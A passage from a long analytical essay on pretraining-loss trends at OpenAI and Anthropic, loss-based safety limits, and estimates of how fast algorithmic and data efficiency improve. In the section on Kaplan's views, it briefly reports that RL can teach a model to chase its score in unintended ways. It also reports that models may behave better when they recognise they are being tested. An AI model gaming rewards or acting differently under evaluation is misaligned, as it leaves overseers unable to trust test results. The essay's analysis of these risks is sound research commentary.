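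Some of the flatness may come from a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokenizer, which has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. OpenAI switched to o200k, which has about twice as many, with GPT-4o. A larger vocabulary can cover the same text in fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for the change.

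If o200k needed, say, 5% fewer tokens for the same code, a model as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.91 ÷ 0.95, or 0.96, under the new tokenizer. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would then be an improvement of about 0.05, which the graph doesn't show. The actual reduction in tokens for OpenAI's code could be smaller, but any reduction would make pretraining look more stagnant than it was.

### The fall in 2026

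The losses then began to drop quickly. Two days after OpenAI released its data, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed it for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted one straight line to the losses up to February 2026 and a steeper one to the later losses, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased November model. The loss falls by about 0.022 a year on the first line and about 0.156 a year on the second, which is 7.1 times as fast.

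Getting from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and just under one year at the later rate. At the later rate, a developer would go from 0.76 to Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 in about five or six months.

The acceleration looks real, but the figure of seven depends heavily on where the lines are drawn. The series has only 13 models, and the steeper line is based on less than a year of releases. The shallow line also averages two very different periods. The loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, then barely moved for years. OpenAI launched ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 in November 2022 and released GPT-4 four months later, so that first drop works out to 0.24 a year, faster than in 2026. That rate is unreliable because release dates are a crude guide to when a company finished pretraining, but the drop does show that OpenAI's loss has fallen in a sudden step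 before.

The contrast also shrinks if we count only the best model so far. OpenAI had a model at 0.876 in February 2025 and one at 0.76 by November 2026 at the latest. Loss therefore fell by 0.116 in at most 21 months, or at least 0.066 a year, which is three times the rate of the shallow line. A fit to every release treats GPT-5.2 as a step backwards from GPT-4.5, but OpenAI had chosen to ship a cheaper model and could still train a better one. Progress was faster in 2026 than in the three years before by either count, but a threefold increase is much less surprising than a sevenfold one, because a return to larger training runs may be enough to explain it.

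According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, since OpenAI admits that its test set is small. A small set makes the level of the loss uncertain. It matters less for differences between models, because every model is tested on the same passages, and chance is unlikely to produce a fall of more than 0.1 spread over several releases. The change to o200k can't explain the fall either, since it came in 2024.

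The choice of code is a more serious problem. Coding agents had become a major product by 2026, and a developer that put more and better code into its pretraining data would see its loss fall faster on code than on ordinary text. The improvement would be real, but narrower than it looks on the graph. OpenAI's researchers also use this number every day to choose between changes to their training methods, so they will tend to keep changes that happen to help on this particular sample.

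Microsoft's figure partly eases these worries. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, reported with OpenAI's permission that MAI-2 Base has a loss of 0.819 on the same test set, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two companies use the same tokenizer, so the losses are directly comparable. If OpenAI's scores had improved mainly because its internal code had leaked into its training data, another company's model would be unlikely to come so close. But Microsoft's result doesn't show that the gains extend beyond code.

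Few other developers could make such a comparison, because Microsoft's access to OpenAI's test set is a special case. Suleyman suggests that laboratories with different tokenizers could report bits per byte:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{loss per token}}{\ln 2} \times \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}}$$

Dividing by ln 2 converts the loss from natural logarithms to bits. The second factor converts loss per token to loss per byte, because a text's length in bytes is the same for every laboratory but its number of tokens is not. If tokens in OpenAI's code averaged four bytes, MAI-2 Base would score 0.819 ÷ 0.693 ÷ 4, or about 0.30 bits per byte. Laboratories would still need to agree on a common test set.

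### Anthropic's curve

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling laws paper, replied for the company. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) shows Anthropic's pretraining loss beside OpenAI's, and both fall over time. Anthropic's curve starts with Claude 1 in 2023. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI publication 机器之心, it ends with three models from August, September and November 2026 that Anthropic hadn't released. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model at the time, on the company's measure of general capability.

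The drop at the end of Anthropic's curve makes it less likely that OpenAI's acceleration is purely a quirk of OpenAI's test, even though the heights of the two companies' curves aren't comparable. This evidence is weaker than a long run of falling losses would be, because so much of it depends on one unreleased model.

Kaplan compared Anthropic's pretraining losses with AECI, the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to IT之家, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.6 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, yet their AECI scores rose from 130 to 133 and then to 140. Anthropic made this ten-point gain in under a year, and on Epoch AI's own scale ten points is half the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. Similarly, OpenAI's o3 scored higher than GPT-4.5 despite having a worse loss.

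Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He thinks its main weakness as a measure of how close a model is to being dangerous is that large-scale RL can raise capabilities a great deal without changing the loss. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

He also expects developers to game the number once something depends on it. This is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. A laboratory could leave a base model slightly worse than it could be and make up the difference afterwards. Restricting pretraining might also push developers towards RL, and a badly designed RL environment can teach a model to chase its score in ways nobody intended.

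Kaplan has some evidence that larger pretrained models don't behave worse. In Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. He cautions that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so part of the trend may be due to models behaving better when they know they are being tested.

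Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on loss and other measures, that they won't cross until they can monitor their models better. He proposed no first limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Kaplan would rather combine tests of finished models with outside auditors and other checks.

According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train, and many took far less. He included models that had advanced the frontier, and added that people tend to overestimate Anthropic's training compute. That limit is less than five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 and less than a quarter of its estimate for Grok 3. If the statement is accurate, Anthropic overtook models trained with much more compute, and better algorithms, data and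 post-training must account for most of its lead over them.

### Why the loss fell faster

More compute could by itself account for a fall as large as OpenAI's. How much it would take depends on the floor, which nobody knows for OpenAI's code. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, ten times the compute removes about a third of the loss above the floor. Applying the same rule to the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 gives very different answers for different floors:

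| Assumed floor | Loss above the floor, before and after | Growth in effective compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.61 → 0.46 | about 5-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.41 → 0.26 | about 13-fold |
| 0.6 | 0.31 → 0.16 | about 40-fold |
| 0.7 | 0.21 → 0.06 | more than 1,000-fold |

The rule comes from DeepMind's experiments on general text and may not hold for code, so only the broad pattern is informative. Pachocki expects models to reach 0.68, which suggests that he thinks the floor is even lower and makes the last row unlikely. Ordinary scaling could account for the other rows. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, which would make it roughly 370 times larger in November 2026 than at GPT-4's release. It is unknown whether OpenAI's own runs grew that much, and Anthropic's evidently did not.

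The table also supports Pachocki's remark that small gains near the floor may represent large leaps. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removes about half of what a model could still learn about this code if the floor is 0.6, but only a quarter if the floor is 0.3.

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a lesser extent to automation, meaning AI systems that do some of the research. It also says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. OpenAI is in the best position to know, but it doesn't quantify how much each factor contributed.

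*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar view from public information. It starts from the widespread belief that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. During that time, OpenAI's researchers kept finding improvements and the company kept adding chips. Spud, the code name for an OpenAI model, dates from about March 2026, almost exactly when METR's line bends, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

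On gw's account, OpenAI solved the problems it was having with large runs, applied its accumulated research all at once, and then did one or more larger runs on the spare chips. The timing fits, since gw guesses that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders usually estimate that a very large training run takes three or four months. gw argues that METR should have treated this as the default explanation and was wrong to leave it out, but doesn't claim to be certain that it is what happened.

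This reading fits the evidence best. It explains both the flat stretch and the sudden fall, and it agrees with OpenAI's own account and with the chip shortage that Transformer described in 2025. But much of it relies on guesses about which model came from which run. It also explains only OpenAI's curve. Nobody has suggested that Anthropic had a similar backlog, so the sharp drop at the end of its curve needs another explanation.

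Automation is the obvious possible explanation there. In a study inside Anthropic, METR found that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AI's growing role in research could account for about 80% of the speed-up. But the study measured Anthropic's finished models. Even if its result applied to OpenAI's pretraining, a doubling of pace would explain only part of a threefold acceleration and little of a sevenfold one.

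OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing a few more numbers. Each model's training compute would let readers separate the effect of scale from that of efficiency, and losses on ordinary prose would show whether the gains are specific to code. OpenAI could also measure the effect of the accumulated research directly by training a small model with the 2026 methods and the same compute as an old model.

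Without those figures, the explanations can only be tested against the next models. If OpenAI was working through a backlog of old ideas and spare chips, its models' loss should fall more slowly once the backlog is used up, and further progress will depend on how fast OpenAI can add new ideas and chips. If AI research assistants were doing more of the work than OpenAI believes, the loss should keep falling at the 2026 rate or faster. A slowdown would be harder to interpret than a continued fast decline, because the loss would also fall more slowly if it were getting close to the floor.

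## How fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling

OpenAI published its losses without the training compute behind them. Outsiders have estimated the training compute of many other models, and researchers use those figures to calculate the factor by which developers reduce the compute needed for a given capability each year. At 3× a year, a capability that takes 9 units of training compute today will take 3 units in a year and 1 unit in two years. Published estimates of this factor range from about 3× to about 60×. Over three years, the lower rate cuts the compute by a factor of 27 and the higher one by a factor of 216,000.

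### Following the cheapest model

One way to estimate the rate is to pick a level of capability and track the smallest amount of training compute with which anyone has reached it. Two models from Alibaba make a small example. Qwen2.5-72B came out in September 2024 and took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, came out in April 2025, about seven and a half months later, and took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP. When it thinks before answering, the newer model outperforms the older one. The compute needed for the older model's level of capability therefore fell by a factor of at least 11 in 7.5 months, which converts to a yearly rate as follows:

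$$\text{yearly factor} = \left(\frac{\text{older model's compute}}{\text{newer model's compute}}\right)^{12/\text{months between them}} = 11^{12/7.5} \approx 46$$

The example comes from Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which uses it to check a larger analysis of models released between March 2023 and September 2025. Scher took estimates of training compute from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of 12 score thresholds, he found the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. The median rate of decline was 16× a year. An average that gave more weight to the thresholds he trusted most was 57×, rounded to 60× in the title.

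The individual thresholds gave rates from 2× to about 30,000× a year. The highest rates arise when a developer releases an inefficient model shortly before a competitor releases an efficient one. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and took roughly a fifth of the training compute. The formula converts this to 5¹², or 244 million times a year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Grok 3 by about a week and took perhaps a tenth of the compute, which gives 10⁵² a year. These rates are so high because xAI had used far more compute than its competitors needed, not because the state of the art advanced that quickly. The formula counts a difference between companies as progress over time. A longer gap between the models greatly reduces this distortion. If GPT-5 had come out two years after Grok 4, the same fivefold difference would imply only 2.2× a year.

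Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind argued in the comments on Scher's post that such a wide spread of results shows that the method is unreliable. He also suspected that the result depended heavily on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which both used unusually large amounts of compute. When Scher excluded them, the weighted average was 44× and the median was still 16×, so Shah withdrew this second criticism. He still thought the method overestimates progress, but agreed that 3× a year is too low for what Scher was measuring.

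Scher was measuring catch-up, meaning how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Once one developer has reached a level of capability, others know that it can be done, and they can often copy the methods or train on the stronger model's outputs. A developer trying to surpass the best existing model doesn't have this help. The catch-up rate is therefore a good guide to how fast a capability will spread to developers with less compute, but it is probably higher than the rate at which better methods improve the best models.

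### Fitting compute, capability and date together

The alternative is to fit a formula to many models at once and let it estimate how much of the improvement came with time. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from the Chinchilla formula and added two growth rates:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{(N e^{g_N t})^{a}} + \frac{B}{(D e^{g_D t})^{b}}$$

Here *t* is the number of years since a reference date. Each parameter becomes more effective at the rate *g_N*, and each training token at the rate *g_D*. Since training compute is proportional to *N* × *D*, the compute needed for a given loss falls by a factor of e^(*g_N* + *g_D*) a year. For models from 2012 to 2023, that factor was about 3, which means the compute needed halved about every eight months. The study covers only pretraining.

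*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this kind of estimate to the way economists measure technological progress, as the growth left over after accounting for increases in measured inputs. In both fields, any error in measuring the inputs ends up in the estimate of progress.

Ho and colleagues, in the *Rosetta Stone* paper behind the capability scores quoted earlier, used a simpler relation:

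$$C = k \log F + b$$

*C* is a model's capability score, *F* its training compute, *k* the gain in capability from more compute, and *b* the quality of its algorithms and data. The value of *k* averaged 0.168 in comparisons of models within three Llama families, chosen because Meta trained each family in the same way at several sizes. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same gain from compute alone, a developer would have to raise log *F* by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or 1.77, by multiplying compute by e^1.77, or about 6. The main estimate is therefore that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 6 each year.

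*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) applied similar reasoning to METR's time horizons. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, ten times the training compute corresponded to about 2.8 times the time horizon. On METR's long-run trend, the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. With unchanged methods, that growth would have required compute to increase about 14-fold each year. If compute actually grew fourfold a year, better methods must have supplied the remaining factor of about 3.4. Whitfill and colleagues' own calculation, using the compute figures for METR's models, gives 3.5.

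A later estimate, from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), uses many more models. The paper relates the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to their training compute, release period and developer. Progress shared by all developers reduced the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.4× a year measured between the midpoints of the two periods. On a mathematics benchmark, the reduction was 11-fold, or about 4.4× a year.

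| Source | Measure of capability | Method | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining loss, 2012–2023 | Fitted formula | 3× (95% interval 1.5–64×) |
| Ho and colleagues | Many benchmarks combined | Fitted formula, *k* from Llama families | 6× (1–50× across families) |
| Same | Same | Fitted formula, *k* from all models | 2.7× (95% interval 1.1–6.5×) |
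| Same | Same | Regression on compute and date | 20× (95% interval 7–40×) |
| Same | Same | Cheapest model at each level | Median 10× (range 2–400×) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | METR time horizon | Fitted formula | 3.5× (95% interval 2–37×) |
| Scher | Ten benchmarks averaged, 2023–2025 | Cheapest model at each level | Median 16×, weighted average 57× |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro, 2022–2025 | Regression with developer effects | About 3.4× |

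The interval in the first row is wider than the one in the original paper, because Epoch AI recalculated it with newer data.

Tracking only the model that reaches each capability level with the least compute tends to give higher rates than fitting a formula to all models. This is partly a selection effect, because that model may rank first due to a training method that suits the benchmark or an error in its compute estimate. The 20× from the regression is an exception to this pattern, but Ho and colleagues put less trust in it because compute and algorithms improved over the same years, which makes their effects hard to separate in a regression.

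Anson Ho, the first author of both Ho papers, wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026 that his best guess was that the compute needed for a given capability falls by 10× a year (80% interval 2× to 50×), counting all training including post-training. Scher's equivalent for catch-up was 20× (80% interval 2× to 200×). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, can see figures that outsiders can't, and guessed "maybe ~4x/year" in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

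On some benchmarks, the compute needed for a given score may have hardly fallen. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated the near-best score that earlier models had reached at each level of pretraining compute, and checked whether later models exceeded it. The old limit still fit the later models well on four of six benchmarks, but in mathematical reasoning it kept rising. Some of the stability may be because scores close to a benchmark's ceiling can't rise much. But Mertens and colleagues also found faster gains in mathematics, so a single yearly rate probably averages over skills that improved at very different speeds.

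The uncertainty about this rate affects both regulation and forecasts of AI progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites 2× to 6× a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain AI, cites 3× to 60×. A law might cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers could match such a model with 10²⁵ FLOP after about two years if efficiency improved 3× a year, or after seven months at 60×. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether automated AI research could keep accelerating without more compute. In that model, knowing the rate of efficiency progress would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about the answer, more than all the other inputs combined.

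### Why the intervals are so wide

Scher's analysis excludes models without an estimate of training compute. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level before Grok 3 did, and plausibly with less compute. Scher had no usable compute estimate for o1, so his trend at that level starts from Grok 3 and falls too steeply. Errors in the estimates also matter, especially for a method that selects the models trained with the least compute. An early version of his analysis found that the compute needed fell by about 200× a year, largely because Epoch AI's database had the wrong compute for a couple of models.

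The fitted formulas depend heavily on a few model families. Ho and colleagues' estimate is 4× a year using *k* from Llama 2 and 20× using *k* from Llama 3.1, where extra compute seemed to help less. When *k* is low, compute explains less of the observed progress, which leaves more for algorithms, and each point of that remainder is equivalent to more compute. Both effects raise the estimate. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain why Llama 3.1 was different.

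Developers mostly don't disclose post-training compute, so the figures usually cover only pretraining. Scher believes this made little difference for most of the models he studied, because their post-training probably used less than 10% as much compute as their pretraining. It matters more for recent models such as Grok 4. When a developer moves compute from pretraining to post-training, the recorded total falls, which looks like a gain in efficiency. Reasoning models also use more compute on each answer, and none of these estimates adjusts for this.

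Developers may also train their models towards the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing benchmarks on which leading labs had published results with benchmarks those labs had ignored. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the published ones. The best models improve by about 0.55 units a year, so the difference equals less than three months of progress, and it could be due to chance. Benchmark training is therefore unlikely to explain most of the measured gains, though both groups of benchmarks could still overstate how well models do on real work.

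*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) raises the most damaging objection. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues assumed that all laboratories have equally good methods at any one date. In reality some are well ahead of others, and a laboratory's methods affect how much compute and data it chooses to use. A company with excellent methods may need only a modest training run to beat its competitors, while a weaker company compensates with a larger one. Scale then looks less useful than it is, and the formula attributes too much of the improvement to the passage of time. If the best laboratories also do the largest runs, scale looks more useful than it is and the formula attributes too little to time.

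Whitfill simulated this using the real dataset sizes and dates. With true progress in data efficiency set at 45% a year, the estimate was 93% when the correlation between a laboratory's methods and its amount of data was −0.5, and 16.5% when it was +0.5. Some evidence suggests that the real estimate is too high. Controlled experiments found an exponent on data of about 0.37, but Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated about 0.04. The rate of progress is calculated by dividing by this exponent, so the estimated growth rate could be about nine times too high. Applying that correction to the whole estimate would reduce the improvement from 3× a year to about 13% a year. Whitfill calls this a first pass because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data.

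Mertens and colleagues' results show that the assumption that laboratories are equally efficient is badly wrong. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute and Microsoft about 60 times as much. Their regression allows for lasting differences between developers and still finds a gain of about 3.4× a year, which is good evidence against a rate as low as 13%. The regression doesn't fully resolve the problem Whitfill raised, because efficiency varied widely even between models from the same company. After adjusting for release period, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Only experiments that vary the method while holding compute fixed would avoid the problem altogether.

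### The falling price of running a model

Users care about a different kind of efficiency, the price of an answer of a given quality. Scher reports that Epoch AI found prices per token falling by factors of 9, 40 and 900 a year at three levels of capability. He also quotes OpenAI's view that a factor of 40 is a reasonable estimate, and his own calculation gives a median of 37.

A price per token is misleading when newer models write more tokens. The two Qwen models are a striking case. To answer all the questions in the Artificial Analysis index, Qwen2.5-72B wrote about 8.5 million tokens, at a cost of around $3.40. Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote about 60 million, mostly because it reasons before answering, and cost around $38. The newer model took about an eleventh of the training compute but cost about eleven times as much to use, at prices from late 2025. (Scher suspects that its price per token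 was well above what it cost the provider.)

Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, avoided this problem by measuring the price of reaching a given benchmark score, including the cost of all the tokens a model writes. According to Scher, they found that this price fell 5× to 10× a year for frontier models in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering.

Part of that fall comes from chips delivering more computation per dollar each year, and part may come from companies cutting high markups on new models when competitors catch up. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models. Any cloud provider can offer these, so their prices should stay close to the cost of running them. After also dividing out the falling price of hardware, they estimated that algorithmic efficiency improved about 3× a year. If computation per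 dollar improves by a factor of 1.5 a year, as Epoch AI estimates, efficiency and hardware together account for a fall in price of about 4.5× a year. Lower markups and other differences between open and closed models would then have to account for the remaining factor of 1.1 to 2.2.

This 3× figure is similar to the lower estimates for training, but it isn't independent confirmation of them, because a developer can trade one kind of efficiency for the other. For example, over-training lowers the price of a given capability but raises the training compute needed to reach it.

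## Where the efficiency gains come from

Anson Ho's best guess, writing for Epoch AI, is that the compute needed for a given capability currently falls 10× a year. If that rate had held for the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, the newer model's methods would be about a million times as efficient. Ho found this hard to believe because the two designs look much alike, except that DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model and uses a different version of attention, the part of a network that relates each token to earlier ones. To explain the fast measured rates, he suggests that a few old innovations may have become more valuable as training runs grew, and that much of the gain may have come from better data.

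### Removing innovations one at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain in pretraining efficiency that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They began with ablations, experiments that remove one component from a model and leave the rest unchanged. If the model then needs twice the compute to reach the same loss, the component improves efficiency by a factor of 2.

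No component removed in the experiments improved efficiency by as much as a factor of 4. The best, which improved it by a factor of around 2, included Adam, an optimizer that adapts how much each parameter is adjusted, and a change to how the network keeps its internal numbers in a stable range. Most of the others improved efficiency by a factor of less than 1.5.

The team also compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a fixed-size memory of what it has read, while a transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens directly. In the smallest experiments, a modern transformer was 6.28 times as efficient as an LSTM, and a "retro" transformer, which lacked four improvements made since 2017, was 4.69 times as efficient. Together, those four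 improvements raised efficiency by a factor of only about 1.3 (6.28 ÷ 4.69).

Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other papers for improvements they hadn't tested: 2× for mixture of experts, 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the gains they had measured themselves gives about 60×, which leaves a factor of more than 350 unexplained.

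### Gains that grow with the training run

The missing factor appeared when the team trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 11 million. With thirty times the compute, the transformer's advantage grew about fourfold, from 6.3× at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26× at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

This happens when one design's loss falls more steeply with compute than the other's. Suppose the two designs share the same floor *E*, and the rest of the loss follows a power law in compute:

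$$L_{\text{old}} = E + a\,C^{-\alpha}, \qquad L_{\text{new}} = E + b\,C^{-\beta}$$

Setting the two losses equal gives the compute that the old design needs to match the new one trained with compute *C*. Dividing that by *C* gives the compute-equivalent gain:

$$\text{gain} = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\alpha} C^{\,\beta/\alpha - 1}$$

If the exponents are equal, *C* drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues found roughly this for Adam and for the retro and modern transformers. If *β* is larger than *α*, as it was for transformers and LSTMs, the gain rises with compute, and the innovation is called scale-dependent.

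The gain from moving from Kaplan's proportions of parameters and data to Chinchilla's depends on scale for a different reason. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the Chinchilla formula is right and calculated, without training any models, how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan's advice. The waste is small at the scales Kaplan's team had tested, but it increases as compute budgets grow, because the developer puts too much of the extra compute into parameters.

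The paper's two headline totals, 6,930× and 21,400×, cover different periods:

| | 2012 to 2023 | Extended to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute at the end of the period | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | close to 10²³ FLOP |
| LSTM to transformer with Kaplan's proportions | 725× | 846× |
| Kaplan's to Chinchilla's proportions | 3.7× | nearly 10× |
| Everything else | 2.6× | about 2.6× |
| Total gain over an LSTM | 6,930× | 21,400× |
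| Share from the two scale-dependent changes (logarithmic) | 89% | 91% |

The compute figures come from a trend line through many notable AI models, so they are far below the compute used to train the largest language models of the time, such as GPT-4 (about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP). In a revised version of the paper, from November 2026, the estimated efficiency gain up to 2023 is 3,360×, with 88% from the two scale-dependent changes. The total is very uncertain, ranging from 485× to 35,860× in the sensitivity analysis, but both versions attribute most of the gain to the same two changes.

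### When extra compute looks like a better algorithm

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a hypothetical developer that switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then changed only the size of its training runs. It supposes that the transformer's advantage over an LSTM grew tenfold by 2025. A formula that assumes each innovation multiplies efficiency by the same factor at every scale would give a tenfold improvement in algorithms over that period, or about 39% a year, even though the algorithm had not changed.

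The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues compared the efficiency of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers with that of two older designs. The gain over LSTMs grew 63% a year, while the gain over ordinary dense transformers stayed at 2×. Both results are correct, but for a developer who already uses transformers, only the comparison with dense transformers shows how much its methods have improved.

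Compute and algorithms can't be cleanly separated as causes of past progress. The transformer gave little benefit without large training runs, and those runs would have produced much weaker models with LSTMs. If compute grew more slowly, measured algorithmic progress would also slow, even if researchers kept working at the same pace.

Small developers also gained much less. At 10¹⁸ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate the total improvement at about 20×, less than the 32× they credit to a decade of better hardware. A researcher with a small budget might not notice an important discovery, since the transformer's advantage at 10¹⁵ FLOP was only about sixfold. Researchers can also overrate an innovation that they have tested only at small scale. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, describes many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

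### Why the extrapolation is weak

The largest transformer experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷. Extending the results to 10²³ FLOP therefore means extrapolating the transformer's curve by five orders of magnitude and the LSTM's by six.

Small errors in the exponents make a large difference over that distance. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.094 for transformers. If the LSTM's exponent were 0.070, then by the formula above, the transformer's advantage would grow by a factor of about 114 between 10¹⁷ and 10²³ FLOP. If the LSTM's exponent were 0.065, the factor would be about 475. Experiments on models this small could easily get the exponent wrong by 0.005.

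The LSTMs may also have been poorly tuned. Researchers have spent years tuning large transformers but very little time tuning large LSTMs. When Gundlach's team stopped using dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, the loss of one small LSTM fell from 6.5 to 5.9. Untried settings might narrow the gap further.

Sanderson and colleagues, whom Gundlach and colleagues cite, put the transformer's advantage at 20× to 50× at an intermediate scale of around 10¹⁹ FLOP. The 26× measured at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP lies within that range, so the advantage may have roughly doubled between the two scales or not grown at all. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate an advantage of 91× for the largest runs of 2017, while Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues put it at 60×. The advantage probably grows with scale, but these comparisons don't establish how fast.

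Scale-dependence also can't explain progress made without much growth in compute. Ho, writing in early 2026, points out that capabilities had kept improving over the previous year although training compute had grown little. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train supports this. Something other than compute must have improved, and data is an obvious candidate.

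### The case for data

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that forecasters use "algorithmic progress" for all the improvement that compute doesn't explain, and that most of it comes from better training data.

Millidge's clearest example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which is far more capable than Meta's older Llama 2 even though he considers their architectures and training setups practically identical. He attributes the difference to Qwen3's data, which included large amounts of mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions written by other AI models. He compares Qwen3 to a child whose parents have prepared it for one exam since birth. Llama 2 trained mostly on web pages with little filtering, and may well do better on subjects nobody tests, such as obscure forum posts from 2008.

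He also points out that Scale AI and Surge AI, which pay people to write and label training examples, each had revenue of about $1 billion, most of it from large AI laboratories as far as he could tell.

Millidge acknowledges that he has no detailed evidence. Qwen3 was also trained on more text than Llama 2, which takes more compute for a model of the same size, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of data quality. Laboratories' spending on expert data shows that they expect it to help, but not how much it does. Millidge makes exceptions for RL with verifiable rewards and for midtraining, though he thinks both depend on good data. By August 2025 he also saw signs that algorithms were starting to contribute more, including DeepSeek's new attention design and Muon, an optimizer that was beginning to replace the AdamW version of Adam.

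### Swapping recipes and datasets

Millidge proposed settling the question by training old and new model recipes on old and new data with the same compute. *pretraining progress is mostly data*, an article published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, reports a small experiment of this kind. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the team chose one public model recipe, from GPT-2 to Olmo 2, and one public dataset. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on far more of the web and is filtered much more carefully.

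The team trained all 49 combinations with 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and some with other budgets up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Losses aren't comparable between models trained on different text, so the team compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data gave a 12.0× efficiency gain over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave a 3.7× gain. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain.

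The two factors multiply to 44, but the models that had both improvements became only about 15× more efficient over six years, or 1.57× a year. Measured in compute, then, the gains seem to overlap a good deal. The article describes them as mostly independent because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores.

The choice of benchmark also matters. The Pile, a diverse dataset that includes patents, legal opinions, code and scientific papers, did worse than the older OpenWebText, but most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A coding test could have ranked the datasets differently.

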